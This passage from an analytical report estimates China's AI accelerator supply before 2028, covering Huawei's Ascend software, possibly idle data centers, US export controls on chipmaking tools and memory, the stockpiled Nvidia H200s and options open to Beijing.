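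A customer who rents part of the network to run a model designed for Nvidia's chips cannot easily do the same. For such customers, the network's real capacity may be much closer to the first *SLAI T-Rex* result than to the second, at least until Huawei or the carriers provide well-tuned software for common models.

Huawei's Ascend 950 supports the style of programming that CUDA uses, which earlier Ascend chips did not. Huawei has also opened up many parts of its CANN software so that outside developers can modify them, and in September it released the code for training its own model, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). DeepSeek V4 ran on Huawei and Cambricon chips from the day it came out in April. TrendForce reported that only Nvidia had done this before, and that support for other chips typically came months later.

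The software for running models now seems to be good enough for commercial use. On 1 December, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the program it uses to run models on Ascend chips. Chi and Xu reported that it generated 138 tokens per second for a single user and brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) per card per hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a $20,000 accelerator in constant use would bring in revenue equal to its purchase price in about seven weeks, before the costs of electricity, servers and staff. However, few carriers could keep their accelerators as busy as DeepSeek does.

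Epoch AI thinks CANN is still years behind CUDA but could improve quickly, because the shortage of Nvidia chips pushes Chinese labs to use Ascend and report its faults. Switching to domestic chips could therefore help close the software gap, though early customers would have to deal with many of the faults.

### Could the data centers stand idle?

Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, has raised the opposite worry, that the new data centers will have too little work. On 11 February 2026, he told analysts that companies wanted to build ten years' worth of capacity in one or two years without having fully thought through its use, according to Gao's *China’s top chipmaker warns rushed AI capacity could sit idle*. Zhao was talking about data centers around the world. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chipmaker warns that rushed AI data center capacity could remain* reports that he compared them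 to those built in China's suburbs in the early 2020s, many of which still had no tenants.

In this warning, Zhao was questioning the demand for data centers, not the quality or supply of Chinese chips. But Tom's Hardware cited it in June as evidence that China's industry doubted whether domestic hardware could keep pace. If Zhao is right, a chip shortage would do less harm because the country would need fewer chips.

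Demand has grown since the warning. In August, SMIC named AI as the main reason for its record second-quarter revenue, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). China AI Dispatch, a newsletter, cites a Reuters report that ByteDance had booked half of Ascend 950 production. Both are weak evidence against Zhao's point, since companies can buy or order chips whether or not their data centers are busy.

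The companies that run models provide better evidence. DeepSeek said in April that it could serve only a limited amount of V4 traffic until Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in the second half of the year, and it promised further price cuts once they were shipping in volume. On 6 December, Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, rated its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said a lack of computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. Tencent has also complained of a shortage.

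National figures aren't enough to show whether domestic chips can do this work. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier, and suppliers shipped about 2 million data center accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to Chi and Xu. That is more than Huawei and Cambricon together are likely to make all year, so the total must include many foreign chips or products from smaller Chinese companies. Most rack space is in use, but a full rack can still contain idle accelerators.

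Machines can also sit idle in one place while another has a shortage. A site in a remote province may have old accelerators, slow connections or no staff who can help customers move their software to Ascend. The planned network could send such a site work that does not need an immediate answer, such as training or processing large batches of documents. But faster links would not help a customer whose model runs badly on the site's chips.

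## What could raise or lower supply before 2028?

Supply could rise fastest if Beijing allowed imports of Nvidia H200s, about 600,000 of which were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026 while it withheld permission. Those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The main risk to supply is that the US Congress tightens controls on chipmaking tools, which would probably hurt Chinese production of memory more than production of logic dies. The Chinese government can also give the carriers priority over other buyers, but that would not increase the total supply of chips.

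### Chipmaking tools

Chinese factories still rely on imported machines, some of which are much easier to buy than others. Every row in the table except the two on lithography comes from Epoch AI's list of tools for stacking and joining dies.

| Step | Main foreign makers | Can Chinese factories buy the machines? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | No |
| DUV lithography | ASML | Some models |
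| Etching vertical holes through memory dies | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | From Tokyo Electron but not from Lam |
| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Export controls apply |
| Thinning wafers | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Yes, with limited restrictions |
| Aligning and bonding dies | Besi, EV Group, SUSS MicroTec | Yes |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | Yes |

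Chinese toolmakers have made some of their clearest progress on machines that China can still import. Naura unveiled a machine in March 2026 for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly through their copper contacts, and Hwatsing has become China's leading maker of wafer-polishing machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines for advanced lithography until after 2030. Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025) also treats lithography as a critical gap, and expects trouble with silicon wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. Photoresist has a limited shelf life, so factories can't stockpile years' worth of it as they can machines.

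Congress may soon restrict chipmaking tools further. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing with a requirement that companies get US permission to service restricted tools in China.

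The bill is not yet law. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. But Congress can still drop such measures from the final bill, as it did in 2025 with a similar one, the Gain AI Act, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

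Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands in opposing the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Their opposition may not stop the bill, because it would extend American controls to European companies.

If the president signs the bill in late December and the 150 days start then, the new controls would begin around the end of May 2027. Until then, Chinese factories would have good reason to buy as many tools as possible, much as Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the December 2024 deadline. The bill could therefore cause tool imports to jump at first.

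A halt to lithography sales in mid-2027 would have little effect on accelerator production before 2028. SMIC needs roughly 10,000 to 15,000 wafers per month to supply dies for 2.4 million accelerators a year, and SemiAnalysis estimates its 7nm-class capacity at about 60,000. Even at a yield of 10%, SMIC would need about 35,000.

Losing access to servicing could lower supply sooner, because SMIC's patterning leaves very little room for error and a poorly maintained machine would ruin more dies. If defects rose by half, the yield of the Ascend 950's dies would fall from 35% to 21% on the earlier assumptions, and SMIC would need about 17,000 wafers per month instead of 10,000. SMIC could probably spare the extra wafers, but smaller designers would find it harder to get any. The effect would be much smaller if Washington readily granted servicing licences.

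Memory is more exposed, because Tokyo Electron can still sell China machines that etch the vertical holes in HBM, and the MATCH Act could end those sales. If CXMT could not add any HBM capacity after May 2027, it would stay at about 40,000 wafers per month on SemiAnalysis's forecast, while the accelerators due in 2028 would need an average of 60,000. Output of accelerators with Chinese HBM that year would be about 2 million instead of about 3 million. Output in 2027 would hardly change, because most of the memory for that year's accelerators would already be in production.

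That is close to a worst case, because CXMT had reportedly stockpiled years' worth of tools by September 2025, and it could still improve its yields on the machines it has.

### Foreign memory

About a third of the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 use foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile that is running out. Once it is gone, smuggling would be the main foreign source. Stopping smuggling completely would reduce Huawei's output by about 80,000 950DTs a year at the 2026 rate, or 5%. If smuggling grew in line with Chinese HBM production, it would add nearly 700,000 950DTs in 2028.

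The worldwide memory shortage may limit smuggling as much as enforcement does. Wang and colleagues expect Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to be less willing to risk breaking export controls while supply is tight. The Chip Security Act, also proposed for the defense bill, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Faisal describes the act as covering finished AI chips, so it might not apply to loose HBM stacks or the partly assembled modules from which Chinese companies recover memory.

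Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch AI calls this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion, even at a very conservative $15 per gigabyte.

At that price, $40 billion buys about 2.7 billion gigabytes, or 13 times as much memory as Chinese companies collected before the 2024 controls took effect. If smuggled HBM cost three times as much, that memory would cost $120 billion, about what the national network might spend on Chinese accelerators in five years.

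Huawei would also run short of logic dies. Producing 11 million H100-equivalents would take about 22 million 950DTs, whose dies would require some 92,000 wafers per month at a 35% yield. That is more than twice what Morgan Stanley expects to be available in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even 11 million H100-equivalents would be only about 11% of Nvidia's output. But a few hundred thousand extra accelerators using smuggled memory would make a noticeable difference to the Chinese plan.

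### Nvidia's H200 and the remaining 20%

If officials measure the 80% target by the number of accelerators, the plan allows one foreign chip for every four Chinese ones. Filling that allowance with H200s would give the network about 43% more computing power than the Chinese chips alone. Washington and Beijing both have to allow the sales, and so far Beijing has been more restrictive.

In January 2026 the US government began reviewing, case by case, applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, pressed staff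 to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Very few H200 chips arrived at first. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each in August. Each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that those chips were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run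 them.

The result was the stockpile of about 600,000 H200s that two unnamed people described to Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Then on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive at the time, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

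The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Kress said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stockpile, or the sources may have overestimated its size.

If the figure is right, Beijing could relieve the shortage quickly. The stockpile matches the arithmetic performance of 1.2 million Ascend 950DTs. Private companies could start installing the chips within months, which would leave more Chinese accelerators for the carriers.

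The carriers could also buy some H200s themselves, if the November 2025 ban on foreign chips in state-funded projects does not apply to the network. Under the earlier budget assumptions, the foreign 20% would come to $29.5 billion over five years, enough for about 980,000 H200s. The chips in Hong Kong would cover about 60% of that number. If the ban does apply, the carriers will have to build the whole network from Chinese chips, rather than the 80% minimum.

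New shipments could become harder to arrange even if Beijing allows them. The AI Overwatch Act, the third measure proposed for the defense bill, would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, possibly including the H200.

### The rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies

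Chinese companies have also been renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, which avoids the import restrictions. The US government issued new export rules on 16 November, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported. The rules took effect on 19 November and require licences for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

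The rule does not affect how many accelerators Chinese factories can make, but it could increase demand for them:

1. A data center operator outside China needs a licence to use advanced chips for a large Chinese customer. If it cannot get one, or does not want to wait, it drops the customer.
2. The customer still needs computing power, but Beijing limits how many Nvidia chips it can import.
3. It orders Chinese accelerators instead, or rents them from a Chinese cloud company that then has to buy more.
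4. Chinese suppliers cannot quickly raise production because they lack memory. Prices go up, or other buyers wait longer.

The effect could be large because Chinese companies might need several domestic chips to replace each one they lose. The average Nvidia chip made in 2026 has about 6.6 times the computing power of the average Huawei chip. Replacing 100,000 of these average Nvidia chips would therefore take about 660,000 Huawei chips, or 44% of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. If the rented chips were H100s or H200s, replacing 100,000 would take about 170,000 Huawei chips. There is no public count of how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad, so the total effect is hard to estimate.

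Some companies will probably do without the lost capacity, at least for a while. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi AI models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot would presumably not expect such a long delay if it could easily buy enough Chinese accelerators.

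The pressure could begin in 2027, depending on how many licences the US government grants and how well it enforces the rule. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits. The AI Overwatch Act also covers remote access, so Congress may write similar limits into law.

The rule could help the national network if companies that lose access to foreign data centers rent from the carriers instead. That would reduce the risk of facilities standing idle, but the carriers would still need the chips to serve these customers. The rule may also give Beijing a reason to let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

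### What Beijing can do itself

Beijing could do the most to raise production before 2028 by making CXMT use more of its wafers for HBM. State investors will hold well over 30% of the company even after its stock market listing, according to Wang and colleagues. There is a precedent at SMIC, which is reportedly licensing its 7nm-class processes to a rival on the government's orders.

On the earlier assumptions, each extra 10,000 wafers per month would give Huawei enough HBM for about 330,000 more 950DTs a year. Those wafers are only about 3% of CXMT's expected capacity at the end of 2026. By switching them to HBM, CXMT would give up roughly $1 billion a year in sales of ordinary memory at early 2026 prices, and more at current prices. The accelerators would be worth $6.6 billion, so the state could afford to compensate CXMT, but money alone would not fix the company's low yields. CXMT would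 have to switch the wafers by mid-2027 to affect all of 2028's output, because of the five-month delay between wafer and accelerator.

Taking SMIC's wafers from phones and giving them to accelerators would help much less, as long as memory remains the scarcer part.

Subsidies usually take longer to work. In 2016, the city of Hefei's investment funds put up 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase of CXMT's founding project. The investment gave China a large memory maker, but CXMT didn't make an annual profit until 2025, and by then it had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan. New money in 2027 could pay for overtime, extra testing equipment or a faster start at factories already under construction, but a factory begun that year would probably contribute little before 2029.

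Beijing could also decide who gets the finished accelerators. Suppose Chinese companies make 2 million in 2027 and the carriers' share rises from half to three-quarters. The carriers would gain 500,000 chips almost immediately, and private companies would lose the same number. Beijing already controls imports of Nvidia's H200 case by case, and TrendForce expects Beijing's promotion of domestic chips to bring priority support for promising Chinese suppliers. Forcing private companies to give up Chinese chips would hurt them more while the government is also blocking most of the Nvidia chips they want, and it could slow the AI laboratories the government is trying to support.

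Changing how the 80% is measured would work even faster. Applying it to all of the network's equipment, for example, would cut the number of Chinese accelerators needed by about a quarter, but the carriers would still have to replace those accelerators with foreign chips or build a smaller network.

Exemptions would have a similar effect. The November 2025 order to remove foreign chips reportedly covered only early-stage projects, and officials could likewise exempt existing data centers that join the network.

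Delay may be the easiest option. The government could link the data centers by 2028 and leave some partly empty until more chips arrive. A carrier that waited from 2027 to 2028 would have roughly twice the supply to buy from, according to the memory-limited estimates, but its customers would have to wait too.
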